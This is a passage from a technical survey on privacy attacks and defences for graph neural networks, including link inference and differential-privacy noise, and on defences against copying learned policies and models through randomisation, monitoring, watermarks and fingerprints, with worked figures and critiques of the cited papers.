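The noise is drawn from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and spreads wider as the budget shrinks. At ε = 5, the count is off by 20 links on average, which hardly matters on Citeseer. The table shows how many links each procedure would leave in Citeseer on average, calculated from these definitions.

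| ε | EdgeRand: real / false links | LapGraph: real / false links | Share of EdgeRand's links that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,459 / 1,487,000 | 11 / 4,721 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 4,508 / 262,000 | 78 / 4,654 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 4,700 / 37,000 | 510 / 4,222 | 11% |
| 7 | 4,728 / 5,036 | 2,209 / 2,523 | 48% |
| 8 | 4,730 / 1,854 | 3,190 / 1,542 | 72% |

LapGraph avoids EdgeRand's many false links but loses most of the real ones. EdgeRand's noisy graphs can also become too large to use. Wu, Long and colleagues ran out of memory on an 11-gigabyte graphics card when they used EdgeRand on the Flickr graph, at every ε from 1 to 4.

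### How confident an attacker can become

If links are independent of each other, Bayes' rule implies that an attacker's odds that a pair is linked can grow by at most a factor of e^ε. A typical Citeseer pair starts with odds of 1 to 1,168. At ε = 5 the odds can rise to 148 to 1,168, a probability of 11%. At ε = 8 they can rise to 2,981 to 1,168, or 72%.

These limits match the shares of real links in EdgeRand's graphs. An attacker who reconstructed the noisy graph perfectly would reach the limit. Wu, Long and colleagues prove a simpler bound, that precision is at most e^ε times the share of pairs that are linked. On Citeseer this bound is 13% at ε = 5, but above ε = 7 it exceeds 100% and no longer limits precision.

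The same ε protects sparse graphs much better than dense ones. The table applies the odds calculation to some of the groups that Wu, Long and colleagues attacked.

| Group of nodes | Pairs that are linked | Limit at ε = 3 | Limit at ε = 5 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 23% |
| Twitch-RU, users with at most 5 links | 0.017% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 34% |
| Twitch-RU, all users | 0.43% | 8% | 39% | 93% |
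| Twitch-RU, users with at least 10 links | 1.4% | 22% | 68% | 98% |
| Twitch-PTBR, all users | 1.6% | 25% | 71% | 98% |

The limits are higher for an attacker with a short list of suspects. For the employer with ten journalists to check, the limit is 23% at ε = 1 and 94% at ε = 5. Links that occur together are also harder to hide, because the attacker can combine the evidence about them. If five links in a family either all exist or all don't, the odds can grow by a factor of e^(5ε), so at ε = 1 those links have no more protection than a single link has at ε = 5.

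### LinkTeller against the noise

Wu, Long and colleagues tried every whole-number ε from 1 to 10 and gave the attacker the correct density of the graph. At small ε, LinkTeller's F1 score was almost 0. Above ε = 5 the noise no longer protected the links reliably, and at the largest values the attack did nearly as well as against an unprotected GNN.

The limits explain why. Without a defence, LinkTeller had a precision of 71.8% on Twitch-RU. The limit for that graph passes 71.8% at about ε = 6.4, and above that the guarantee is too weak to rule out the attack's undefended precision. On Flickr, the undefended precision was 33.8%, which the limit doesn't reach until about ε = 8.5.

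After the owner added noise, users with many links were much easier to attack than users with few, although the number of links had made little difference before. Wu, Long and colleagues suggest that random changes easily hide the few real links of a less connected user. Judging by the table, another reason is that pairs of less connected users are much less likely to be linked in the first place.

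For most graphs, the GNN's classification performance fell as ε shrank. Wu, Long and colleagues judged the loss against a network that uses only the features and therefore can't leak any links. This comparison led to different advice for different graphs:

- If the GNN is much better than the features-only network, the owner can afford some noise. On Twitch-RU at ε = 7, the protected GNN still beat the features-only network, and LinkTeller found relatively few links among the less connected users.
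- If the GNN is only slightly better, nearly every amount of noise that stops the attack makes the GNN much worse. Most of the cases they tested were of this kind.
- If the GNN is worse, as on the protein graph PPI, the owner should leave the links out.

On Twitch-ENGB, noise slightly improved the predictions. The GNN had trained on the much denser Spanish graph, so a few extra links may have made the British graph more similar to the training data.

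### Adding noise to sums and counts

EdgeRand and LapGraph disguise millions of possible links, but a GNN only needs a summary of each node's neighbours. GAP adds noise to that summary, which is the sum of the neighbours' feature vectors. If no vector is longer than 1, adding or removing a link changes the sum at each of its two ends by at most 1, however many nodes the graph has.

LPGNet reduces the summary to counts. For each node, it counts the neighbours in each cluster of similar nodes, adds Laplace noise, and uses the noisy counts as extra features. A paper with three neighbours in one cluster and one in another would have the counts (3, 1, 0, …) before the noise is added. One link changes one count at each end, so for a single release the average error per count is 2/ε, or 2 neighbours at ε = 1.

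*Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* compared these designs, along with Eclipse and PrivGraph, at ε = 7. Eclipse compresses the adjacency matrix before adding noise. PrivGraph groups nodes into communities and builds a new graph from noisy information about the links within and between them. The attacker used the influence method on groups of 100 nodes and knew the exact number of links in each group. The table shows the GNN's accuracy and the approximate share of inferred links that were real.

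| Defence | Cora: accuracy | Cora: inferred links that were real | Emory: accuracy | Emory: inferred links that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 100% | 90.7% | 100% |
| EdgeRand | 74.0% | 98% | 89.1% | 99% |
| LapGraph | 61.6% | 84% | 87.1% | 98% |
| Eclipse | 72.5% | 46% | 83.8% | 43% |
| LPGNet | 70.1% | 29% | 71.4% | 29% |
| PrivGraph | 43.9% | 24% | 50.4% | 26% |
| GAP | 59.5% | 3% | 68.0% | 22% |

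EdgeRand lowered accuracy on Cora by nine points and protected almost none of the links. Over the whole graph, it would add about 3,300 false links to the 5,429 real ones, enough to disturb the predictions. But each connected group of 100 nodes in the test has at least 99 real links, and EdgeRand would add only about four false ones. An attacker who already knows that a group is connected can therefore recover nearly all of its links.

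GAP and LPGNet were less accurate than EdgeRand on both graphs but leaked far less, so comparing them at equal ε is unfair to GAP and LPGNet. EdgeRand would need a much smaller ε to offer similar protection against this attack, which would lower its accuracy too. Cora has seven classes, so the paper is wrong to dismiss GAP's 59.5% there as close to random guessing between two. Comparing GAP with a features-only network would be more useful, because it would show whether GAP's noisy sums were worth using.

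*GRID* reports that GAP loses less accuracy, dropping to about 60% only at ε = 1. The target models in *GRID* were trained on far more labelled nodes, which may explain the difference.

### Using private links at prediction time

Wu, Long and colleagues add noise to the graph and use the noisy version for both training and prediction. A GNN uses links again when it makes predictions, so if Alice trained on a noisy graph but answered Bob from the real one, changing one user's features would still change the predictions for that user's real friends. With the noisy graph used for both steps, Bob can send any number of queries without learning more about the real links than that graph reveals. If the GNN makes predictions about a separate graph, Alice adds noise to that graph too. This doesn't use up more of the privacy budget, because the two graphs have no links in common.

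The same principle applies to noisy sums and counts. An owner who stores them and answers every query from the stored values reveals nothing further, but recalculating them from the same real links with fresh noise uses up more of the privacy budget each time. Ten independent releases at ε = 1 can add up to ε = 10, and an attacker's confidence that a typical Citeseer pair is linked could then reach 95%.

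### Returning less information

Owners who don't want to change how a model is trained can restrict its outputs. Returning only labels should hinder LinkTeller, but it barely weakened most of the similarity attacks by Wu, He and colleagues.

Rounding the probabilities is a milder restriction, and an attacker can often get around it with a larger change to the input. In the earlier path a–b–c, raising a's feature from 1 to 1.01 moves b's output by 0.003 and c's by 0.002. Rounding the outputs to one decimal place would hide both changes. But if Bob doubles a's feature, b's rounded output goes from 1.1 to 1.5 and c's from 0.9 to 1.1, so he can again tell the direct neighbour from the more distant one. The larger change would be easier for Alice to notice.

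Neither restriction relies on secrecy, since an attacker can see from the answers which one the owner has chosen.

### Disguising neighbours in the outputs

*GRID* adds noise to the posteriors of an already trained GNN. On Cora, the average cosine similarity was 0.94 between linked nodes and 0.63 between unlinked ones. The defence tries to make linked nodes look like nodes several links apart, three in the main tests. For each chosen node i, it looks for the noise sᵢ that minimises

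Dᵢ = Σⱼ sim(vᵢ + sᵢ, vⱼ) − Σₖ sim(vᵢ + sᵢ, vₖ)

where v is a node's posterior, j runs over i's neighbours and k over the nodes three links away. The similarity measure, sim, is the sum of the correlation and the cosine similarity. The noisy numbers must still be valid probabilities, the winning class must stay the same, and the absolute changes to a posterior may add up to no more than a set budget, usually 0.4.

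Separate changes to both ends of a link could cancel out, so the defence adds noise only to a set of core nodes that includes at least one end of every link that needs hiding. On Pubmed, the core set was 3,201 of 19,717 nodes. Limiting the noise to these nodes cut the computing time from about 12.5 hours to under 2 and improved the protection.

The table shows the attacks' AUC against graph convolutional networks. The stronger attacker has the node features and part of the graph. In the last column, this attacker also knows how GRID works and trains the attack to treat nodes three links apart as linked.

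| Graph | Posterior distance: no defence / GRID | Stronger attacker: no defence / GRID | Stronger attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.942 / 0.691 | 0.981 / 0.711 | 0.792 |
| Cora | 0.930 / 0.685 | 0.964 / 0.704 | 0.793 |
| Pubmed | 0.869 / 0.675 | 0.970 / 0.708 | 0.774 |
| AIDS | 0.701 / 0.592 | 0.979 / 0.739 | 0.723 |
| ENZYMES | 0.631 / 0.564 | 0.891 / 0.681 | 0.715 |

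Attackers did better on four of the five graphs when they knew about the defence. The paper acknowledges that other attackers might do better still, and a very simple method probably would. GRID never changes a label, so it can't stop an attacker from marking every same-label pair as linked. By the earlier estimates for Citeseer, this rule would be right about 88% of the time on a balanced sample, compared with 69% for the stronger attacker in the table without knowledge of the defence. The rule can't single out individual links in a large graph, but it shows that GRID's scores on balanced samples overstate the protection.

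Posteriors can also become less useful even when the labels don't change. Within the budget, a fake-account detector's posterior of (0.70, 0.30) could become (0.51, 0.49). A social network that reviews the most suspicious accounts first would then have a less accurate ranking.

GRID protects less well against influence attacks. On a graph attention network trained on Citeseer, it lowered LinkTeller's precision from 83.6% to 58.7% but its recall only from 84.0% to 75.0%. The AUC figures for LinkTeller under GRID are doubtful. On all five graphs, they match those for a posterior-based attack to two decimal places, so one set may be a copying error.

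### Training on a substitute graph

*Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* proposes a defence called private graph reconstruction, or PGR, which trains the final GNN on a graph that contains none of the real links:

1. The owner trains an ordinary GNN on the real graph and records its predictions for the unlabelled nodes.
2. The owner starts a new graph with the same nodes and features but no links.
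3. A second GNN takes one training step on the new graph, using the known labels.
4. Among the pairs that have no link in the real graph, the owner links the pair that should bring the second GNN's predictions closest to the recorded ones.
5. The owner repeats steps 3 and 4 until the new graph has enough links.

The substitute can have far fewer links than the original. On Citeseer, a substitute with 30% as many links gave about the same accuracy, and on Emory, a dense social network, 3% was enough. In the main tests, PGR never reduced accuracy by more than 0.87%.

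The table shows what share of the inferred links were real when the attacker tried to reconstruct the whole graph. Without PGR, every link that the influence attack inferred was real.

| Graph | Random guessing | Posterior distance, no defence | Posterior distance, PGR | Influence, PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.15% | 19% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Citeseer | 0.09% | 20% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Emory | 3.2% | 13% | 7.5% | 0.1% |

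On balanced samples, PGR reduced the influence attack's accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing. Against graph convolutional networks, the similarity attack still classified 66% of pairs correctly on Cora and 61% on Citeseer. PGR trains its GNN to reproduce the original model's predictions, so marking same-label pairs as linked should again work better than the tested attack.

On Emory, the influence attack did far worse than random guessing because it finds links in the substitute graph, where PGR never puts a real link. An attacker who knows this can rule out the pairs it identifies and try again. In the paper's test of this second attack, leakage, measured as the overlap between the real and inferred graphs, rose by at most 0.4 percentage points. A gain this small is unsurprising on a sparse graph. If the substitute for Citeseer has 1,420 links, even a perfect first attack would rule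 out only 1,420 of 5.5 million pairs.

PGR alone has no formal privacy guarantee. A real link can never appear in the substitute graph, while an unlinked pair may be linked there, and differential privacy does not allow that difference at any finite ε. The paper therefore also combines PGR with edge-private methods such as Eclipse, so that the substitute graph depends only on noisy information about the real links. It reports that this version leaked less than PGR alone, with similar accuracy.

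The tests covered only transductive GNNs. If new users joined a social network, the owner would have to add them to the substitute graph without using their real friendships, or the GNN's answers could expose those friendships again.

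## How can an owner hinder copying or prove that it happened?

An owner can try to make copying harder, detect it as it happens, or prove afterwards that a rival's model is a copy. These aims need different tools. A defence that makes copying harder leaves no evidence, so an owner who wants to convince a court needs something like a watermark, which does not prevent the theft.

### Randomising among nearly equal actions

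Behzadan and Hsu proposed making a policy less predictable without letting it act badly. In each state s, the policy finds the action a* with the highest estimated total reward, Q(s, a*), adds every other action a for which

Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) < Ω

and picks one of them at random. Ω is the largest loss the owner will accept from one choice. Suppose Ω is 1. If pushing the cart left is worth 80 and pushing it right is worth 79.5, the policy picks either push with equal probability. If pushing right is worth only 60, the policy always pushes left. (The published pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, which would admit only the harmful alternatives.)

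Behzadan and Hsu ran no experiment, so the actual loss of reward is unknown. The limit applies to each choice, so losses can add up. Over 500 steps of pole balancing with Ω = 1, the total loss could reach 500, which is the whole score. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 points per episode, the owner would have to set Ω to 0.02, and few states might then offer a choice between actions.

The protection is also doubtful. An attacker who records enough runs will see both pushes in similar states and learn that either works. Behavioural cloning then reproduces the random policy. The copy earns about as much reward as the original, so the attacker has little reason to care that the two often choose different actions in the same state.

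Chen and colleagues also suggest adding randomness, or training with a secret algorithm that the attacker can't identify. Secrecy would help little if, as Behzadan and Hsu's results suggest, a copier doesn't need to know the algorithm.

### Policies that contradict each other

*Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) uses randomness in a way that harms the copier more. The owner trains several policies that each do the task well but act differently in the same states, and runs one at a time. An observer who pools the recordings without knowing which policy produced each one learns a mixture of the policies. The training improves the individual policies while making this mixture worse.

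Suppose a patrol robot has to go once round a ring of 20 cells. One policy always moves clockwise and another anticlockwise. Each finishes in 20 steps, so the owner can use either without slowing the robot. A surrogate that sees only the robot's current cell learns to move either way with probability ½, so it wanders back and forth and needs 400 steps on average to finish.

This defence works only against an attacker who ignores the robot's previous moves. If the attacker adds the previous move to the surrogate's input, the surrogate can learn from the recordings that the robot always keeps its direction, and it also finishes in 20 steps. The attacker could instead sort the runs by direction and clone only one group. The defence also needs a task with several good solutions, so it does not suit tasks where most states have only one safe action.

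### Distorting answers about unfamiliar graphs

*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, published in August 2026, protects GNNs that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. Its defence, GraphRP, leaves the trained weights alone and adds a learned vector to the numbers that each layer computes for every node:

H̃ = H + α(G) · λ · tanh(δ)

Here H is the layer's normal output, δ is the learned vector and λ limits its effect. The factor α(G) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how unusual the queried graph G is. To calculate it, GraphRP summarises the graph's structure, including how many links its nodes have and how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other. It then finds the squared distance d between this summary and the nearest of several typical summaries from the owner's data:

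α(G) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(d − τ)))

The threshold τ separates familiar graphs from unfamiliar ones, and γ sets how sharp the separation is. With γ = 10, α is 0.05 for a graph 0.3 below the threshold and 0.95 for a graph 0.3 above it. The owner trains δ to keep the answers correct on their own data and to change them on graphs from elsewhere.

The table shows accuracy in percent when the target returned class probabilities. The attacker tried three surrogate designs, and the last two columns show results for the most accurate copy.

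| Dataset | Target, no defence | Target, GraphRP | Best copy, no defence | Best copy, GraphRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 94.5 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 78.2 |
| ENZYMES | 66.3 | 64.7 | 68.5 | 57.5 |
| NCI1 | 84.5 | 81.6 | 82.0 | 68.2 |

The best copies lost 11 to 15 points but remained useful. NCI1 has two classes of about equal size, so 68.2% is well above guessing. The target lost up to 3 points, more than the paper's stated limit of 2%.

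These losses were measured only on test graphs that resemble the training data. A chemist who asked in good faith about a new kind of molecule could get a distorted answer with no warning. GraphRP also misclassifies up to 6% of familiar graphs as suspicious.

In the paper's tests on MUTAG, attackers gained little by making their queries resemble the owner's graphs. With one surrogate design, GraphRP held the copy to 60.3%. The copy reached 61.5% when the attacker trained a generator to imitate the structure of the owner's graphs, and 63.6% when the attacker mixed 10% of the owner's private data into the queries. Neither test covers a rival with a large collection of similar molecules, whose queries would all resemble the owner's graphs and get nearly exact answers.

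The paper also proves a lower bound on how much worse a copy must perform than the target. The bound includes a subtracted term that grows as the attacker's graphs become easier to tell apart from the owner's, and this term can reach twice the largest possible loss. The bound therefore guarantees little in the cases where GraphRP distorts its answers most.

### Detecting a copier who behaves normally

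Monitoring can expose an attack that needs strange queries, such as sensor readings that would put a robot below the floor. For GNNs, the defence ADAGE monitors how varied a client's queries are. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* points out that ADAGE needs a stored history of queries, so an attacker gets some correct answers before ADAGE reacts.

An attacker who only watches a policy at work, for example by filming a delivery robot, sends no queries and leaves nothing unusual in the owner's logs. The attacker in Chen and colleagues' experiments does run the agent, but in its normal environment, where the agent meets the same states as it would for any customer. Chen and colleagues suggest that imitation learning might leave a recognisable query pattern, but concede that queries are hard to analyse when all of them are normal states.

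The amount of use is also a poor sign of copying, because an honest customer could easily run the agent for longer than the 1,000 steps in Behzadan and Hsu's smallest recording. A copier who asks the target for corrections, as in DAgger, is easier to notice, because the surrogate's mistakes lead to queries about states that the target rarely visits.

### Secret triggers

A watermark is a hidden behaviour that the owner adds to a model and can later look for in a suspected copy. Chen and colleagues tested what was then the most common design for policies, which uses a secret sequence of states that never occur in normal operation. For pole balancing, they defined five such states and a required push for each. The correct push earned a reward of 1 and led to another secret state, while a wrong push ended the episode with a reward of −1. They trained the policy until it did well in both this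 secret environment and the normal one. To check a suspected copy, the owner runs it in the secret environment and looks at its reward.

Chen and colleagues then copied watermarked policies trained with DQN, PPO and A2C. Each copy earned the same reward as its target in the normal environment. In the secret environment, the copies behaved quite differently from their targets, so the owner could not identify them. The copies had learned nothing about the triggers because the recordings contained only normal states. The owner can still use the watermark to catch someone who steals the policy file itself and runs it unchanged.

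Five triggers are also weak evidence. Suppose an unrelated policy always takes the same action in a given state, and that action is equally likely to be a left or right push in each trigger state. The policy has a 1 in 32 chance of making all five required pushes. With 20 trigger states, the chance would be about one in a million. A marked policy that samples its actions can also fail the check, because one wrong sample ends it. If the policy makes the required push 99% of the time, it completes a 200-step check only 13% of the time. Chen and colleagues say this is why the marked DQN policies scored higher in the secret environment than the PPO and A2C ones.

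### Fingerprints for graph neural networks

A fingerprint relies on features that a model already has, so the owner doesn't have to change its training. *GrOVe* (2023) compares the suspect model's embeddings with the target's. Two GNNs trained separately usually give the same node different embeddings, even on the same data, but a surrogate trained to reproduce the target's embeddings ends up with similar ones. The verifier runs the target and the suspect on the same nodes, and a classifier trained on known copies and known independent models predicts whether the suspect is a copy.

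Comparing the models' labels would be less reliable, because an independently trained model could agree with the target almost as often as a copy does. On the ACM dataset, the target models in *GrOVe* were 90.6% accurate on average and independent models were 91.9% accurate, and two models with these accuracies must agree on at least 82.5% of the nodes. Surrogates from two kinds of extraction attack agreed with their targets on 93.1% and 95.4%.

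The paper reports that this method can tell copies from independent models. However, a surrogate trained only on the target's labels is much less likely to develop similar embeddings. The verifier also needs the suspect's embeddings, which a competitor who sells only labels would not normally reveal. And if the verifier compares embeddings number by number, a thief could rotate them all and undo the rotation in the final layer, so that the embeddings no longer match but the predictions stay the same.

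### Reading a mark from a robot's movements

An owner who suspects that another company's robot runs a stolen policy may have no access to its software. Amir and colleagues designed a watermark, CoNoCo, that the owner can read from a recording of the robot's movements. It uses the random noise that many policies add to their actions:

a = μ(o) + Σ(o) · ε

Here o is what the robot senses, μ(o) is the action it would take without noise, Σ(o) sets the size of the noise, and ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. CoNoCo generates ε from a secret key and filters it so that it varies mostly within a chosen band of frequencies. At any single step, the noise has the same distribution as it would without CoNoCo.

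To check a robot, the owner regenerates the secret noise and measures how closely the recorded movement follows it within the band. In the simplest case, the strength of this match, C, satisfies

C² = S / (S + 1)

where S is the power of the watermark in the recording divided by the power of everything else, including the robot's ordinary motion. If the two are equally strong, C is 0.71. If everything else is nine times as strong, C is 0.32. The robot's mechanics can weaken or delay the noise without changing this relation, provided that they are linear and stay the same over time.

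CoNoCo worked on motion-capture recordings of a real wheeled robot, with about 50 seconds of movement per test, and detection from simulated camera footage was nearly perfect. The robots' rewards stayed about the same. In a pendulum task, the first frequency band interfered with balancing, so Amir and colleagues had to choose a lower one. The method doesn't work on deterministic policies because it needs a policy that adds noise.

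A thief who discovers the band could filter it out. Amir and colleagues argue that this would also damage the robot's ordinary motion, and they show this on an artificial policy with 60% of its motion in the band. But they advise owners to choose a band that the policy uses little, and filtering out such a band would do little damage.

Liu and colleagues tested this kind of removal on a simpler mark, a sine wave added to the actions of two large robot models. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a filter lowered the share of marked episodes detected from 82% to 17% for π₀.₅ and from 95% to 18% for LingBot-VA. The filter changed the actions only slightly.

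### Hidden marks and copied marks

Liu and colleagues' own watermark is harder to find because it changes the random numbers from which the model generates each short sequence of movements. In selected sequences, the usual numbers z are replaced by

z′ = √(1 − β²) · z + β · r

where r comes from a secret key and β sets the strength of the mark. If z and r are independent and each has variance 1, the variance of z′ is (1 − β²) + β² = 1, so z′ looks like ordinary noise to anyone without the key. To check a suspect, the owner searches for the random numbers that would make the original model produce the recorded actions and compares them with r.

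Liu and colleagues tested both models on two sets of robot tasks. With 16 episodes per check, they detected the mark every time at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, though the actual rate was 2.4% in one of the four combinations of model and task set. They could also pick the right key from 33 candidates, so an owner who gave each customer a different key could trace a leak. But in one combination, strong smoothing or added jitter hid the mark in more than 80% of checks, even with 64 episodes, while the robot still completed about 95% of its tasks.

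Copying removed the mark. After behavioural cloning, the AUC for telling students of marked models from students of unmarked ones was 0.504 for π₀.₅ and 0.508 for LingBot-VA, about the same as guessing. For example, if the target's action in some state averages 0.50 and varies by about 0.10, the key determines which variation occurs on which occasion but changes neither the average nor the spread. A student learns those two figures and then draws its own random numbers, so it doesn't reproduce the key's pattern. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that copying might remove CoNoCo as well. They didn't test this, but a student that learns only the average and spread would lose that mark for the same reason.

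Liu and colleagues then tried a deliberately repetitive mark. They made a list of 20, 80 or 160 fixed shifts and used the robot's current state to choose which one to add to the random numbers. In the example, such a shift might raise the average action in that state from 0.50 to 0.55 every time, and the student would learn 0.55. The AUC after cloning was between 0.74 and 0.87.

The regularity that lets a student learn the repetitive mark can also help a thief find it. A thief who ran the robot through many similar states might notice that its average action changes sharply between nearly identical states, and could smooth out these jumps before training a copy. The repetitive mark also no longer looks like ordinary noise, and it allows far fewer distinct keys. The hidden mark avoids these weaknesses because it has no pattern for a student to learn.

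An AUC of 0.74 is too low to support an accusation by itself. If that figure is for single episodes, and the episodes are independent, Liu and colleagues' formula for combining evidence implies that 16 episodes would be enough to detect about 90% of marked copies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If an unmarked student resembles a marked copy, recording more of its episodes won't correct the false alarm.

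### Marks in how agents share work

In *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) watermarked the choices of a routing agent, which assigns each step of a job to one of many specialised agents or tools. A thief could copy the agent's policy from the logs that routing systems keep for billing and debugging.

DUOW scores every candidate from 0 to 1 by how well its description fits the step, how quickly it responds and how busy it is. If the gap between the top two scores is small enough, a secret key and the next bit of the owner's mark determine which of the two candidates gets the work. With the default settings, the gap must be less than (1 − s)², where s is the higher score, so the limit is 0.16 when s is 0.6 and 0.01 when s is 0.9. The owner can later recalculate the scores and read the bits from the suspect's choices.

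The system kept at least 99.2% of its original success rate, even when DUOW marked every step. Zhang and colleagues then trained two language models on the marked logs. On tasks from those logs, the team usually recovered more than 95% of the mark, although one result was 85%. They recovered much less on new tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B as the student and 60% of the steps marked, they recovered 28% on a set of tool-calling tasks and 37% on a set of database tasks, compared with 10% and 7% for an earlier method, AgentMark.

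The students probably memorised many of the marked choices. The key changes what a choice means from step to step, seemingly at random, so a student can learn what the router did in recorded tasks but learns little that applies to new ones. An owner would therefore do best to test a suspect on tasks from logs the thief could have seen. Zhang and colleagues did not test routers trained on unmarked logs, so their results don't show how often the check would flag an innocent developer.

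DUOW can't mark anything if each job has only one suitable agent. If several are suitable, a thief can choose among them just as the owner can. Choosing at random between nearly equal agents would scramble the mark, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this would reduce the system's performance by less than 1%.
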